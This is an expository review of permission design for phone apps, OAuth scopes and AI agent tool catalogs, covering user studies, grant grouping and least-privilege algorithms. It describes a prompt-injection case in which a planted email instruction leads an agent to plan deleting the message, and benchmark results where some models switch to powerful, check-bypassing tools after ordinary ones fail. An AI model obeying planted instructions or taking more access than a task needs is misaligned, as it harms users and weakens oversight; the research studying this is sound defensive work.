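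Many people had granted access without remembering it. In the first survey, 47% said they had never given an outside app access to their Google account or were unsure whether they had. Of the 95 people in that group who came back, 52 had done so. The researchers then asked the 143 people with at least one such app about up to three of those apps. Of these people, 33% could not recall authorizing at least one, and 49% had not known that at least one had access to data in their account. These results measure what people remembered, and some of the apps had had access for years, so people may have understood the permission screen when they approved it and forgotten it later. A forgotten grant is likely to stay in place, since about 80% of people with such apps said they rarely or never reviewed them.

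People also worried about the wrong permissions, at least from a security point of view. They were most concerned about apps viewing their personal information, which can be as little as what they have already made public. Over 70% were slightly concerned or not concerned at all about the other five of the six most common permissions, including full control of a Gmail account. Balash and colleagues suggest that people transfer their trust in Google to any app that connects to it. One participant wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." However, only about a dozen answers expressed this idea. A simpler explanation is that people may have been judging whether the permission suited the app and ignoring how much damage it could do. They rated full control of their email as more necessary than access to personal information, and a mail app does need to handle mail.

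People may also approve a list while objecting to some of the permissions on it. Of the people with outside apps, 61% had an app with at least one permission they considered unnecessary, but the consent screen had usually made them accept every permission or none. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) found the same on phones. In that study, 36 people used modified Android phones for a week and were then shown moments when an app had used a protected resource. At least 80% would have blocked at least one of these uses, and overall the participants wanted to block more than a third. Android's install screen had not let them refuse one permission and keep the app.

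### Experts who read on everyone's behalf

Defenders of permission lists can accept all these figures and reply that most people don't need to read a list if somebody competent does. Felt (2012) disputed a claim on a web-standards mailing list that Android's security model was a joke because everyone clicks through. Felt wrote that about 18% of people look at the permissions for a given installation, about 60% look occasionally, and about 20% have avoided an app because of its permissions.

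The laboratory study gives this reply some support. Five of the 25 participants knew about permissions and described at least 70% of them correctly. These five could warn others through user reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants looked at while choosing the coupon app. Six participants had already learned something about permissions from a review or a news article.

How well this works depends on how many people use the software. Suppose that 8% of users (two out of 25) read permissions, understand them and act on them. An app with 1,000 users then has about 80 such readers, while a server with ten users has a 43% chance of having none. The 8% is very uncertain and probably too high, because someone who once cancelled an installation won't catch every bad app. But a phone app with millions of users is clearly more likely to have an expert reader than an obscure MCP server is, and a custom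 server inside one company may never have an outside reader.

Most extension stores run an automated review before anyone can install an extension, sometimes with a manual review for sensitive permissions. Many malicious extensions have still got through. Kariryaa and colleagues cite a May 2020 report on 111 extensions, with more than 32 million downloads in total, that collected passwords, login tokens and screenshots. Such cases don't show how many other malicious extensions reviewers stopped, but they suggest that reviewers have to examine what the code does with its access, because they can't tell a password thief from an ad blocker from the permission list alone.

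Technical experience doesn't necessarily make people good at reading permissions either. *I have no idea how to make it safer* reports on interviews with 21 browser extension developers, who often acknowledged the risks of their own extensions but lacked the knowledge or resources to protect users. Chamseddine and Candea (2012), in *Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User*, write that in their experience even technical users decide by intuition, because it is hard to work out what several permissions allow in combination. This is an impression, not a measurement, but judging combinations is the most important problem for agents, because an expert can review one server for everyone who uses it but can't review the combination of servers that a particular user has connected.

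Administrators are probably the best candidates for the role of expert reader, because they can see which servers the company connects and reading requests is part of their job. But there seems to be no study that tests administrators the way Felt and colleagues tested phone users. Administrators may also lack the full permission list, as they do in the Microsoft 365 marketplace.

### Warnings that did change choices

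Experts can also pass on their judgment as a rating. Rajivan and Camp tested this in their simulated store by giving each app a privacy score and showing it as frowning faces, eyes or padlocks, while a control group saw no icons. Half the participants in each group first answered a short questionnaire that got them thinking about privacy. People who saw no icons chose mainly by user rating, while those who saw icons weighed both privacy and user rating in their first two choices in each category. By the third and fourth choices, when fewer good apps were left, only people who had seen padlocks and answered the questionnaire still clearly favored the more private apps.

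Rajivan and Camp think padlocks did best partly because more padlocks meant more privacy, just as more stars meant a better rating. The experiment can't confirm this because the padlocks differed from the other icons in both picture and direction, since more faces or eyes meant more risk.

In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Gopavaram, Bhide and Camp (2020) added cheers when someone selected a low-risk app and jeers when they selected a high-risk one. People who got both padlocks and sounds chose apps that requested less, and they took no longer to decide. Padlocks alone or sounds alone had an inconsistent effect.

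The trial with the working app store gave mixed results. In the search for photo apps, the apps people chose averaged 4.97 padlocks out of five, compared with 4.69 for downloads in Google's own store. Only three of the 60 participants chose PicsArt, which ranked second in Google's store for that search but had just three padlocks. For weather apps, participants' choices differed from those in Google's store but gave them no more privacy, averaging 4.25 padlocks against 4.26. Momenzadeh and colleagues count this as a success too, because the choices differed. The lack of a control group also weakens the comparison, which is between 60 people in one town and everyone who uses Google's store.

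When people see the permissions also matters. Gopavaram and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Kelley and colleagues in which people chose apps with fewer permissions when the list was on the app's description page, which they saw before deciding. However, the participants were choosing for an imaginary friend, and people tend to be more cautious on someone else's behalf.

A short, early warning can influence people who would never read a list of permissions, but they then rely on whoever produced the rating. In both the simulated store and the experiment with sounds, the researchers assigned the scores at random and participants followed them, so a careless or dishonest rating would presumably have influenced them just as much.

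### From phone apps to a list of 300 tools

The phone studies tested people under fairly easy conditions. Wijesekera and colleagues reported an average of four permission requests per installation. Each permission was worded the same way for every app, so someone who learned what "read contact data" meant could apply that knowledge to the next app. Even so, only about one person in six looked at the permissions, and participants in the laboratory misdescribed or could not explain most of the permissions of an app they used.

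Nobody appears to have tested how well people read an agent's tool list, so applying these results to a list of 300 tools is extrapolation. The safest assumption is that people don't pay more attention to a longer list. At five seconds per tool, reading all 300 would take 25 minutes. A very long list might put some people off, since 24% of respondents in the 2012 survey said they had turned down an app for requesting too many permissions. But someone who wants an agent because it can use many services will expect a long list.

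Comprehension is harder to estimate reliably. If people understood tools as well as the laboratory participants understood Android permissions, the average person would get 183 of the 300 wrong, and the best would get 51 wrong. Some tools may well be easier to understand, because "send email" is plainer than "read phone state and identity". Others are harder, such as the database tools that run whatever query the model writes.

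Users would almost certainly find it harder to work out what an agent can't do than what a phone app can't do. Felt and colleagues considered it infeasible for anyone to remember all of Android's permissions, and recommended cutting them to a number people could look up and remember. MCP has no fixed list of tools to remember, because each developer defines their own. Even if a user sees no tool for deleting files, the agent may be able to delete them with a tool for running commands. Users would also have to consider what tools can do in combination, and 300 tools form 44,850 pairs.

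The base-rate problem would also affect agents with hundreds of tools. If only one tool in a hundred were dangerous, and dangerous tools were spread at random, about 95% of 300-tool catalogs would contain at least one. Warnings that an agent has a dangerous tool would then be even more common than permission warnings were on Android.

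## Grouping many permissions into a few grants

When a permission list is too long to read, the usual solution is to group the entries. An agent with twelve mail tools can request "access to your email" in one line, and a catalog of 300 tools might shrink to twenty or thirty lines.

Grouping can mean two designs. With display grouping, several permissions share one label on the screen, but the system grants each separately. The user of a mail agent might open the "Email" entry, approve reading and refuse sending. With grant grouping, approving one permission also grants the others in its group, so a user who lets the agent read mail also lets it send mail.

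Display grouping can mislead people, as the category headings on Android's old install screen did, but it gives apps no extra access. Grant grouping does give apps extra access, which the user may not know about.

### How Android's groups work

Android has grouped permission grants since version 6.0, which Google released in October 2015. That version also made apps request sensitive permissions while running instead of at installation. According to *Permissions on Android*, in Google's Android Developers documentation, a permission group is a set of logically related permissions, and groups reduce the number of dialogs.

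Android 6 sorted the 24 permissions that needed the user's approval into nine groups, according to *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020). The camera and microphone groups had one permission each, while the phone group had seven, including permissions to read the phone's identity, place calls and read the call history.

*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) gives an example of the risk in grouping permissions. A login app asks to read text messages to pick up one-time codes. Android shows a dialog for the SMS group, and the user approves. A later update adds the permission to send text messages. Because the user has already approved a permission in the SMS group, Android grants the new one without a dialog. A criminal who then takes over the app can use it to send messages to premium-rate numbers.

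Google narrowed this behavior in Android 8. Before that, when a user approved one permission, the app also immediately received every other permission in the group that its manifest listed. The Android Developers site calls this behavior incorrect. An app written for Android 8 or later receives only the permission it requested, but if it later requests another in the same group, Android still grants it without asking the user.

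Taking access back is also hard, because the settings screen has one switch per group. Akanji and colleagues point out that on Android 16, the version they tested, an app can ask for photos alone and later gain access to videos through an update. A user who wants to take back the videos has to switch off the photos as well. Android Developers also warns programmers that permissions can move between groups without notice, so a group may not contain the same permissions as when the user approved it.

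### What apps gained without asking

Calciati and colleagues measured how often apps could gain permissions this way. They compared the manifests of consecutive releases of the same app and flagged any new permission whose group was already present in the earlier release. They took 13,109 apps from ApkPure, an independent app store, and about 795,000 from AndroZoo, a research archive. About 17% of the ApkPure apps and 7% of the AndroZoo apps had at least one flagged permission. The method assumes that users had approved everything the earlier release requested, so these figures measure opportunities to gain permissions rather than observed grants.

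Many of the gains also gave the app no new access. In 39,737 of the 55,442 flagged AndroZoo apps, the update requested permission to read the phone's storage when the app already had permission to write to it, which includes reading. Other apps requested the user's approximate location when they already had access to the exact one. Calciati and colleagues leave these cases out of their diagrams of the gains. The remaining gains total about 1,550 for ApkPure and 23,600 for AndroZoo. Even if each belonged to a different app, at most about 12% of the ApkPure apps and 3% of the AndroZoo apps gained anything new.

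Some of those gains were serious. Calciati and colleagues ran 400 app releases by hand and examined the most suspicious in detail. A keyboard app with more than 100 million installs already had permission to read the phone's state. When an update added access to the call history, Android granted it automatically. The app contained code that sent the history to a server, although this code was hard to trigger. A call blocker that could already read contacts gained access to the phone's accounts and sent users' email addresses, encrypted, to an outside server. A children's quiz app uploaded the whole contact list. Because the researchers looked for bad cases, these examples don't show how common such behavior was, but they do show that some developers used the automatic grant to take data.

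Most developers probably had ordinary reasons. Calciati and colleagues found reachable code that used the new permission in at least 56% of cases, as one would expect from apps adding features. In Akanji and colleagues' larger, newer dataset, 98% of the apps with silent gains fell below the study's threshold for malware (detection by 20 antivirus engines). Apps above the threshold had somewhat higher odds of a silent gain, but most of that difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the number of permissions each app requested.

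That dataset contains 2.24 million apps with more than one version, and 17% of them gained a permission inside a group they already used. The figure probably overstates the problem. The rule for counting gains doesn't exclude redundant ones, and the data begin in 2013, when phones still asked users to approve new permissions in an update. The number of apps with silent gains peaked in about 2016 at roughly 22,000 a year and had fallen to between 500 and 2,700 by 2022–2024. (Thirteen years at the peak rate would give only 286,000 apps, well short of the 381,026 in the total, so the yearly counts must leave some apps out.)

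Android 16 still automatically grants an app new permissions in a group where the user has already approved one. Akanji and colleagues installed small test apps on Android 16 phones, approved one permission in each of the nine groups, and updated the apps to add another. Android granted the new permission in every group, with no dialog or notification.

They also built an app that tells the user when this happens. On one phone with 214 apps, it reported 23 silent gains by 13 apps in 96 days, or about one notification every four days. One phone is a tiny sample, but the result suggests a platform could keep short group labels and still tell users about additions without overwhelming them.

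Automatic grants do weaken the old incentive for developers to request permissions before they need them. A developer can start with fewer permissions and add a related one from the same group when a feature needs it. The user sees no extra request, and the app doesn't hold the permission until then.

### What people think a group covers

Grant grouping would be less of a problem if people knew what they were approving. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, tested whether they do with 359 crowd workers, about half Android users and half iPhone users. Each person saw four random permission dialogs and ticked everything they thought the app could do after the user pressed "Allow".

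Only 22 of the 359 people got all four right (6.1%). The figure is easy to misread, because it doesn't mean that people understood 6% of the groups. Someone who had an even chance of getting each question right would get all four right about 6% of the time. An answer also counted as wrong if it missed a single correct option. The results for individual Android groups are more informative:

| Android permission group | Completely correct answers |
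|---|---|
| Location | 80.5% |
| SMS | 64.9% |
| Camera | 55.7% |
| Calendar | 48.6% |
| Storage | 16.7% |
| Phone | 10.3% |
| Contacts | 8.3% |
| Call log | 8.3% |

People usually knew the obvious permission in a group and missed the others. The phone dialog mentions only making and managing phone calls. Of those who saw it, 79% knew the app could make calls, but 76% didn't know it could also read the phone's unique ID, which lets a company track the owner. For contacts, 90% knew the app could read them, a third knew it could add new ones, and fewer than a quarter knew it could read the address of the user's Google account.

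Shen and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to misunderstand groups with more permissions. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The correlation is based on averages for only four group sizes and is not statistically significant (p = 0.114). Larger groups also had more boxes to tick, which makes a perfect answer harder even for someone who understands the group fairly well. The call log group was among the worst understood even though it is small. More than a third of people who saw its dialog thought it also gave access to contacts.

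Better labels may help more than smaller groups. The SMS dialog mentions both sending and viewing messages, and about 80% or more of respondents recognized each ability. The contacts dialog uses only the word "access", which most people took to mean reading. The iPhone location dialog offered a choice between "always" and only while the app is in use, and 82% of respondents understood that "always" included background use. Shen and colleagues cite a 2013 study, done before the dialog offered this choice, in which only 17% knew that apps in the background could have the same access as the app on the screen. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, since they involve different kinds of data or different years.

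Understanding a permission group had a modest effect on what people approved. In a second survey, Shen and colleagues asked 1,200 people whether they would allow a request from each of three imaginary apps. Among Android users, 58% of those who understood a ride-sharing app's request for calendar access still allowed it, compared with 66% of those who didn't. Across the three apps and two platforms, three of the six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in each of those the users who understood the permission were less likely to allow it.

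### From 446 methods to 107 scopes

OAuth scopes are the closest thing to permission groups in most agent connectors. A scope is a grant group because approving it allows every API method it covers. Additions to a scope can be less visible than additions to an Android group. An Android developer has to add a new permission to the manifest, where a researcher can find it. But when a service adds a method to an existing scope, every app that already holds the scope gets access to that method without changing its request.

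Services differ greatly in how broadly they group their methods. These six are among the ten that Zhu and colleagues cataloged for *MiniScope*:

| Service | API methods | Scopes |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 79 | 10 |
| Google Calendar | 37 | 17 |
| Google Storage | 81 | 5 |
| Slack | 247 | 84 |
| Dropbox | 120 | 13 |
| Zoom | 184 | 47 |

An agent connected to Gmail, Slack and Dropbox has access to services with 446 methods (79 + 247 + 120) and 107 scopes (10 + 84 + 13) in total. The paper lists 465 methods and 111 scopes for this combination. The 19 extra methods probably come from Slack, for which the researchers generated 266 test requests, one per method.

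Grouping methods into scopes shortens the list to about a quarter of its length. At five seconds per line, reading the methods would take 37 minutes and reading the scopes 9, which is still far longer than most people will spend on a consent screen. Slack alone accounts for 84 of the 107 scopes. Google Storage has only five, which anyone could read in half a minute, but they cover 81 methods, so a user learns little from each one about what the agent may do.

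A connector seldom requests every scope, so its consent screen will usually be shorter than these totals. How much shorter depends on how the service arranges its scopes. Google Calendar has one scope that covers all the others, so an agent can get complete control of the calendar with one line on the consent screen. Dropbox has no such scope, and each of its methods belongs to exactly one of its 13 scopes, so an agent would need all 13 for full access. A user who judged risk by the length of the list would therefore worry more about Dropbox, although both agents would have full access to their service.

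### Rebuilding the hierarchy

Zhu and colleagues compared scopes by their methods, not their names, to find out which scopes contain others. They took each scope's methods from the service's public documentation. If scope B permits every method that scope A permits and at least one more, B is broader and goes above A. When several scopes are broader than A, the one with the fewest methods becomes its parent.

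Suppose a mail service has one scope for listing and reading messages, a second that adds sending, and a third that also adds deletion. The second and third scopes both contain the first, but the first scope's parent is the second, because that is the smallest scope that contains it. The three scopes therefore form a chain from reading to sending to deletion. A separate scope for changing the vacation reply would stand on its own, since it neither contains the others nor fits inside them.

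Zhu and colleagues' hierarchies for Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar are up to five levels deep, while those for Slack, Zoom and Dropbox are mostly flat collections of unrelated scopes. The researchers attribute this to design philosophy, because some services are designed around a few broad scopes and others around many narrow ones.

Scope names often suggest a different hierarchy from the one based on the methods each scope permits. In Google Calendar, `events.owned.readonly` permits all the methods of `events.readonly` and more, although its name sounds narrower because it is limited to events on calendars the user owns. Similarly, `events.owned` includes the methods of `events` and adds actions that only an owner can take. In Outlook, `Mail.Read` permits some methods that `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't, although its name sounds like a subset. A developer who chose the narrower-sounding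 scope in these cases could give the agent methods it didn't need.

The names are still informative, because they describe which events an agent can reach, while the hierarchy describes what it can do with them. The scopes for reading public events and for reading the user's own events permit exactly the same methods, so the hierarchy merges them into one. To a user, the difference between a published conference schedule and their own medical appointments is probably the most important thing about the request. A hierarchy built from methods can't represent that difference, but users who see only a list of names can't tell how the scopes differ in the methods they permit.

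### Why neither broad nor narrow groups are enough

Broad groups tend to be ineffective at stopping attacks. In an attack that Zhu and colleagues describe, a user asks an agent to answer an email about an event. The agent has permission only to read mail. The email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying, so the agent adds the deletion to its plan and has to ask the user for full access to Gmail. The user notices the mention of deletion and refuses. If the user had approved full access the week before, the agent could have deleted the message without asking. *MiniScope* acknowledges that it does not protect against attacks that stay within a scope the user has already granted.

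Narrow groups tend to fail on legibility, because they make the list longer or the requests more frequent. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, with a language model playing a security-conscious user. This user had to confirm about four times as often when the system asked about each method separately as when it asked about scopes. Because the user was simulated, the result doesn't show whether people would read the requests that remain after grouping.

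Even a scope that covers a single action can be too broad. Slack's standard permission for sending messages lets an agent write to anyone in the workspace. To stop the agent from sending a customer list to the wrong person, a grant would have to name the channel or the recipient. Zhu and colleagues consider adding such limits but leave them optional, because they fear people would approve so many detailed requests without reading them.

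Many existing groups are worse than the trade-off requires. For example, only a tenth of respondents understood Android's phone group, which also combined reading the phone's identity with placing calls. Splitting such a group can make it safer, though it adds one more line. Google did this in Android 9 by moving call history into its own group. By 2020, silent permission gains in the SMS and call log groups had fallen 80% from their 2017 level, according to Akanji and colleagues. Google Play had also restricted both groups to apps such as the phone's default dialer, so the split alone doesn't explain the drop. The call history permission also remained hard to understand after the split, and only 8.3% of respondents in Shen and colleagues' survey understood it.

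The SMS group has the opposite problem. Nearly two-thirds of people understood it completely, but granting it to an app that only needed to read login codes also let the app send messages. A better explanation would not have fixed that, because users could not approve reading without also approving sending.

### Other ways to draw the groups

Android mostly groups permissions by the type of data or the part of the phone they use. These groups are easy to name, and people already think in terms of photos, contacts and messages. But reading a contact and changing it fall in the same group, although they can do very different kinds of harm. Narrower data types don't separate reading from changing, and they can also confuse people. Apple's Health permissions let a user share step counts without sharing heart rate, but 48.5% of the iPhone users who saw a request for steps thought it would include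 heart rate. This error is safer than the opposite one because the app gets less than the user expects, but it could lead people to refuse a harmless request.

**Grouping by consequence** puts actions that could do similar amounts of harm together. *Tyche* (Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) applied this to SmartThings, whose door-lock permission covered both locking and unlocking. Three security researchers rated the risk of 146 device functions, and a clustering algorithm divided them into low, medium and high risk. It classed locking a door as medium risk and unlocking it as high. An app that locks the door at night could then request medium-risk access to the lock without being able to unlock it. High-risk access includes the lower levels, so the user has at most three choices per device.

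In a survey, 400 crowd workers gave ratings that closely matched those of the experts. When Rahmati and colleagues converted three existing apps to the new scheme, the apps kept working with 60% less access to high-risk operations. This is the best evidence for any of the alternatives, though three apps is a very small sample. The survey asked how worried people were about individual actions, but it didn't test whether they would understand a request for "medium-risk access" or refuse a high-risk one.

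Risk levels can also create new over-privilege. In Tyche's table, finding out whether a door is locked counts as high risk, presumably because the information could help a burglar. An app that only displays the state of the lock must therefore request the level that includes unlocking. For wall switches, turning on and turning off are both high risk, so the scheme can't separate them.

For agents, the harder problem is who assigns the levels. Three experts could rate every function on SmartThings, but they couldn't keep up with more than a million tools on live MCP servers. Developers rating their own tools would have an obvious reason to choose a low level. A tool's risk also depends on its arguments, since the same email tool can send a draft to the user or a password to a stranger.

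**Grouping by reading and writing** is simpler, and many services already offer read-only scopes. One of the simulated users in the *MiniScope* study permanently approved every read-only scope and decided about everything else case by case. This required fewer confirmations than applying the same strategy to individual methods. The survey results for the SMS dialog suggest that people can understand both kinds of access when the label names them. But a read-only grant does little to prevent data theft. The keyboard app, the call blocker and the children's quiz all gained permissions to read. An agent that can read private mail and fetch web pages may be able to leak the mail through a web address, even if its user hasn't approved any writing.

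Chamseddine and Candea propose grouping permissions by services that users would recognize. They argue that Android's permissions were both too broad and too narrow because they described parts of the device. Their design splits internet access by website, so a BBC news app could reach only the BBC's addresses. It also uses a single permission, "act as a phone", to replace the technical permissions a calling app needs, such as recording sound, using a Bluetooth headset and unlocking the screen. They estimate that an advanced user would need a couple of dozen such permissions instead of Android's 130.

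This approach is attractive because it can make one permission narrower and another easier to read. But the researchers built only two of the components, one that restricts internet access and one that collects usage statistics, and they didn't test whether people understood the new permissions better. The approach works best for software with one recognizable purpose. "Act as a phone" describes a calling app well, but a user would learn almost nothing about a general-purpose agent from "act as an assistant."

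**Grouping by reversibility** would let an agent do anything the user can undo and restrict everything else. Nobody appears to have tested it with users. It suits files, where moving a document to the trash is much less serious than erasing it, but it fits other actions badly. Unlocking a door counts as reversible because the agent can lock it again, but that doesn't undo a burglary committed in the meantime. Reading a document changes nothing that would need undoing, but the user can't take back the contents once the agent has sent them to someone else.

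## Deciding which of two grants is smaller

The principle of least privilege depends on each task having a smallest sufficient grant, however a service groups its permissions. Permission to read one folder is clearly smaller than permission to read the whole disk. But a grant can combine several scopes, and two grants may both be sufficient for a task while each allows something the other doesn't.

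Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a meeting from last month into next week. The agent has to list events, read one and create another. An imaginary calendar service offers four scopes:

| Scope | Methods the task needs | Other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `view` | list events, read event | list calendars, read settings, find free times | 5 |
| `add` | create event | import event | 2 |
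| `edit` | list events, read event, create event | change event, move event, delete event | 6 |
| `full` | list events, read event, create event | all of the above, share calendar, delete calendar | 12 |

The user could approve `view` together with `add`, or `edit` alone, or `full` alone. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares such grants by their footprints. The footprint of a grant F, written A(F), is the set of operations its scopes allow. F is no larger than another grant G if A(F) ⊆ A(G), meaning G allows everything F allows.

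By this test, `edit` is smaller than `full`. But `edit` allows the agent to delete events, which `view` and `add` don't, and `view` allows it to read the calendar's settings, which `edit` doesn't. So `edit` and the combination of `view` and `add` are incomparable, because neither footprint contains the other. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a strictly smaller footprint, so this task has two minimal grants and no smallest one.

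The service could solve the problem by adding a scope for just the three methods. In general, a scope limited to what two incomparable grants have in common would still cover the task and be smaller than either. But other tasks need other combinations of methods, and adding a scope for each combination would again make the list too long to read.

Testing whether a task still works without a permission doesn't settle which grant is smaller either, because the test finds permissions the agent can drop but not ones it could replace with narrower ones. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to the rule files that coding agents read. It removes one permission at a time, reruns the task in a correspondingly restricted sandbox, and treats the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes its functional tests. In the calendar example, a grant of `view` and `add` would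 pass because the agent needs both. A grant of `edit` alone or `full` alone would also pass, because removing the only scope leaves the agent with nothing.

### How MiniScope chooses

Zhu and colleagues get a definite answer by giving every scope a numerical weight. Their system, MiniScope, whose solver found the connectors' surplus scopes, searches for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers the methods in the agent's plan. It uses an integer linear program, a standard technique for making a set of yes-or-no choices that minimizes a total.

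Each scope v has a variable x_v, which is 1 if the scope is in the grant and 0 if it isn't. Each scope also has a weight w_v, the number of methods it allows, and the integer program minimizes the sum of w_v · x_v over all scopes. For each method in the plan, a coverage constraint requires the grant to include at least one scope that allows that method.

For the calendar, with v, a, e and f standing for the variables of `view`, `add`, `edit` and `full`, the program is:

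- Minimize 5v + 2a + 6e + 12f
- List events: v + e + f ≥ 1
- Read event: v + e + f ≥ 1
- Create event: a + e + f ≥ 1

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Any grant with `full` has a total of at least 12. Without `full`, `edit` alone satisfies all three constraints with a total of 6, and adding anything else raises the total. Without either, the first two constraints require `view` and the third requires `add`, for a total of 7. The solution is therefore `edit` alone.

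A simpler approach would be to combine the narrowest scope for each method, which here gives `view` and `add`. Zhu and colleagues rejected this because it doesn't always find the smallest grant when several scopes allow the same method. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

The program's answer depends heavily on the cost model. `edit` allows the fewest methods, but it lets an agent delete events when its task is only to copy a meeting. If methods that change data counted double, `view` and `add` would total 9 and `edit` would total 10, so the program would choose `view` and `add` instead. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the cost model and leave finding the best one to other research.

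The result also depends on which scopes the agent already holds. MiniScope fixes the variables for those scopes at 1 and looks for the addition with the lowest total weight. An agent that had `view` from an earlier task would need only `add`, which has a weight of 2, so it would end up with `view` and `add`. A new agent given the same task would get `edit`.

Adding up the scopes' method counts can also give the wrong answer when scopes overlap. Two scopes with four methods each, three of them shared, allow five methods but are counted as eight. The program would instead select a single scope that allowed those five methods and one more, because it is counted as six, although its footprint is strictly larger.

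Zhu and colleagues also asked five language models to choose the scopes, giving them the plan, the list of methods each scope allows and an instruction to follow least privilege. The proprietary models found an optimal grant 70–83% of the time and the open-source models 20–34%. The models did worst on services with deep scope hierarchies and on tasks that involved several services. For Dropbox, whose scopes don't overlap, some models made no mistakes on simple requests.

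These scores measure agreement with MiniScope's cost model. A model that chose `view` and `add` for the calendar task would count as over-privileged, because its grant costs 7 instead of 6, even though a cautious user might prefer it. But the cost model can't explain the models' insufficient grants, which became more common as tasks needed more methods.

### Incomparable grants at Microsoft and Google

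To find out how often real services have this problem, Xu used the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations each permission allows. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, and has 919 permissions. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods in 517 APIs. Xu generated tasks by grouping operations that act on the same kind of resource, and then listed every minimal grant for each task:

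| Tasks | Number | No unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, app acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, app acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, app acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, methods of one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Xu built these tasks from the tables rather than observing them in use, so the percentages don't show how often a working agent would face such a choice. The Google result depends less on how the tasks are built, since random combinations of two, three or five methods gave 3.4–4.0%, whereas Xu grouped the Graph operations in only one way. The same conflicts also recur across tasks, so the 147 affected tasks in the first row involve only 51 different sets of minimal grants.

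One of the Google cases involves BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. An agent that has to read a project's metadata can use either of two minimal grants. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods in 10 services, and 144 of those methods change data. The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope allows 565 methods in 27 services. Xu counts 61 of those methods as changing data, but classifies methods mainly by the type of web request, so some of the 61 may only read data. An attacker who controlled the agent could do more damage to BigQuery data with the first grant but see far more of the company's other data with the second.

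Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how many operations they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an app can use a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. For typical Microsoft Graph conflicts, the widest minimal grant allowed about three times as many operations as the narrowest. An agent could therefore follow least privilege perfectly and still have much more access than another agent that also did so.

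Microsoft gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the levels usually don't help to choose between incomparable grants. In the two main Graph modes, 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs had equal levels, mostly because the scale is coarse. Even when one grant's footprint strictly contained the other's, the levels were equal about 61% of the time.

Two grants can also deserve the same level when one reaches far fewer endpoints (the addresses at which programs call operations). Either of two minimal grants lets an app list and create OAuth permission grants. Microsoft puts both at level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11. An app that can create permission grants may be able to give itself or another app more access, so the narrower permission is probably also very dangerous despite its low endpoint count.

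Other measures can conflict, so they don't settle which grant is smaller. Xu ranked each pair by the number of operations, the number that change data, the number of services and whether the grant reaches any administrative functions. At least two of these measures produced opposite rankings for 28.7% of the incomparable pairs at Google and for 15.7% and 23.4% in the main Graph modes.

These conflicts arise when the operations are fixed, but an agent can often complete the same task with different operations. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that one valid plan may need a secret stored on the user's machine while another needs a remote service. Reorganizing the scopes would not make either plan a smaller version of the other.

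Requesting permissions one step at a time, as MCP recommends, seems to do little harm. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight Google methods in which the agent always took the narrowest grant for the next step. The agent ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases, depending on the workflow's length. The simulation kept each workflow within a single API and didn't include Microsoft, where conflicts are more common.

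### Do agents choose needlessly powerful tools?

A minimal grant matters less if an agent uses its permissions sparingly. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, an agent that has to change one employee's manager can use the normal HR form or write directly to the employee database, which bypasses the usual checks.

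The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the second call works. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made the behavior much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

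General safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, and both did far better on a test of harmful agent behavior. On ToolPrivBench, where lower is better, one improved slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other got worse, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this problem worked better and brought Qwen3-8B down to 27%.

ToolPrivBench's scoring also misses much of the unnecessary use of powerful tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. Kimi K2.5 was over-privileged in 18.0% of them by the original definition, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once before switching to a powerful one, and the original definition doesn't count such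 a switch, even though retrying would have worked.

A low score can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.5% in the rerun but completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried the three ordinary tools, reported the errors and stopped. Stopping is safe, but users with an unreliable connection might respond by granting broader access. The scores aren't entirely stable. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun, where it often called tools that didn't exist.

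Parkinson and colleagues then labelled each tool with a privilege class (read, write or administer) and a "cost" from 1 to 10. This lowered the over-privilege score of every model that had room to improve, by up to 19.3 percentage points, but for most models the main change was that agents switched to powerful tools later. Combining the labels with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. Qwen3.5-397B then completed 51.1% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Even with the best settings, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without one.

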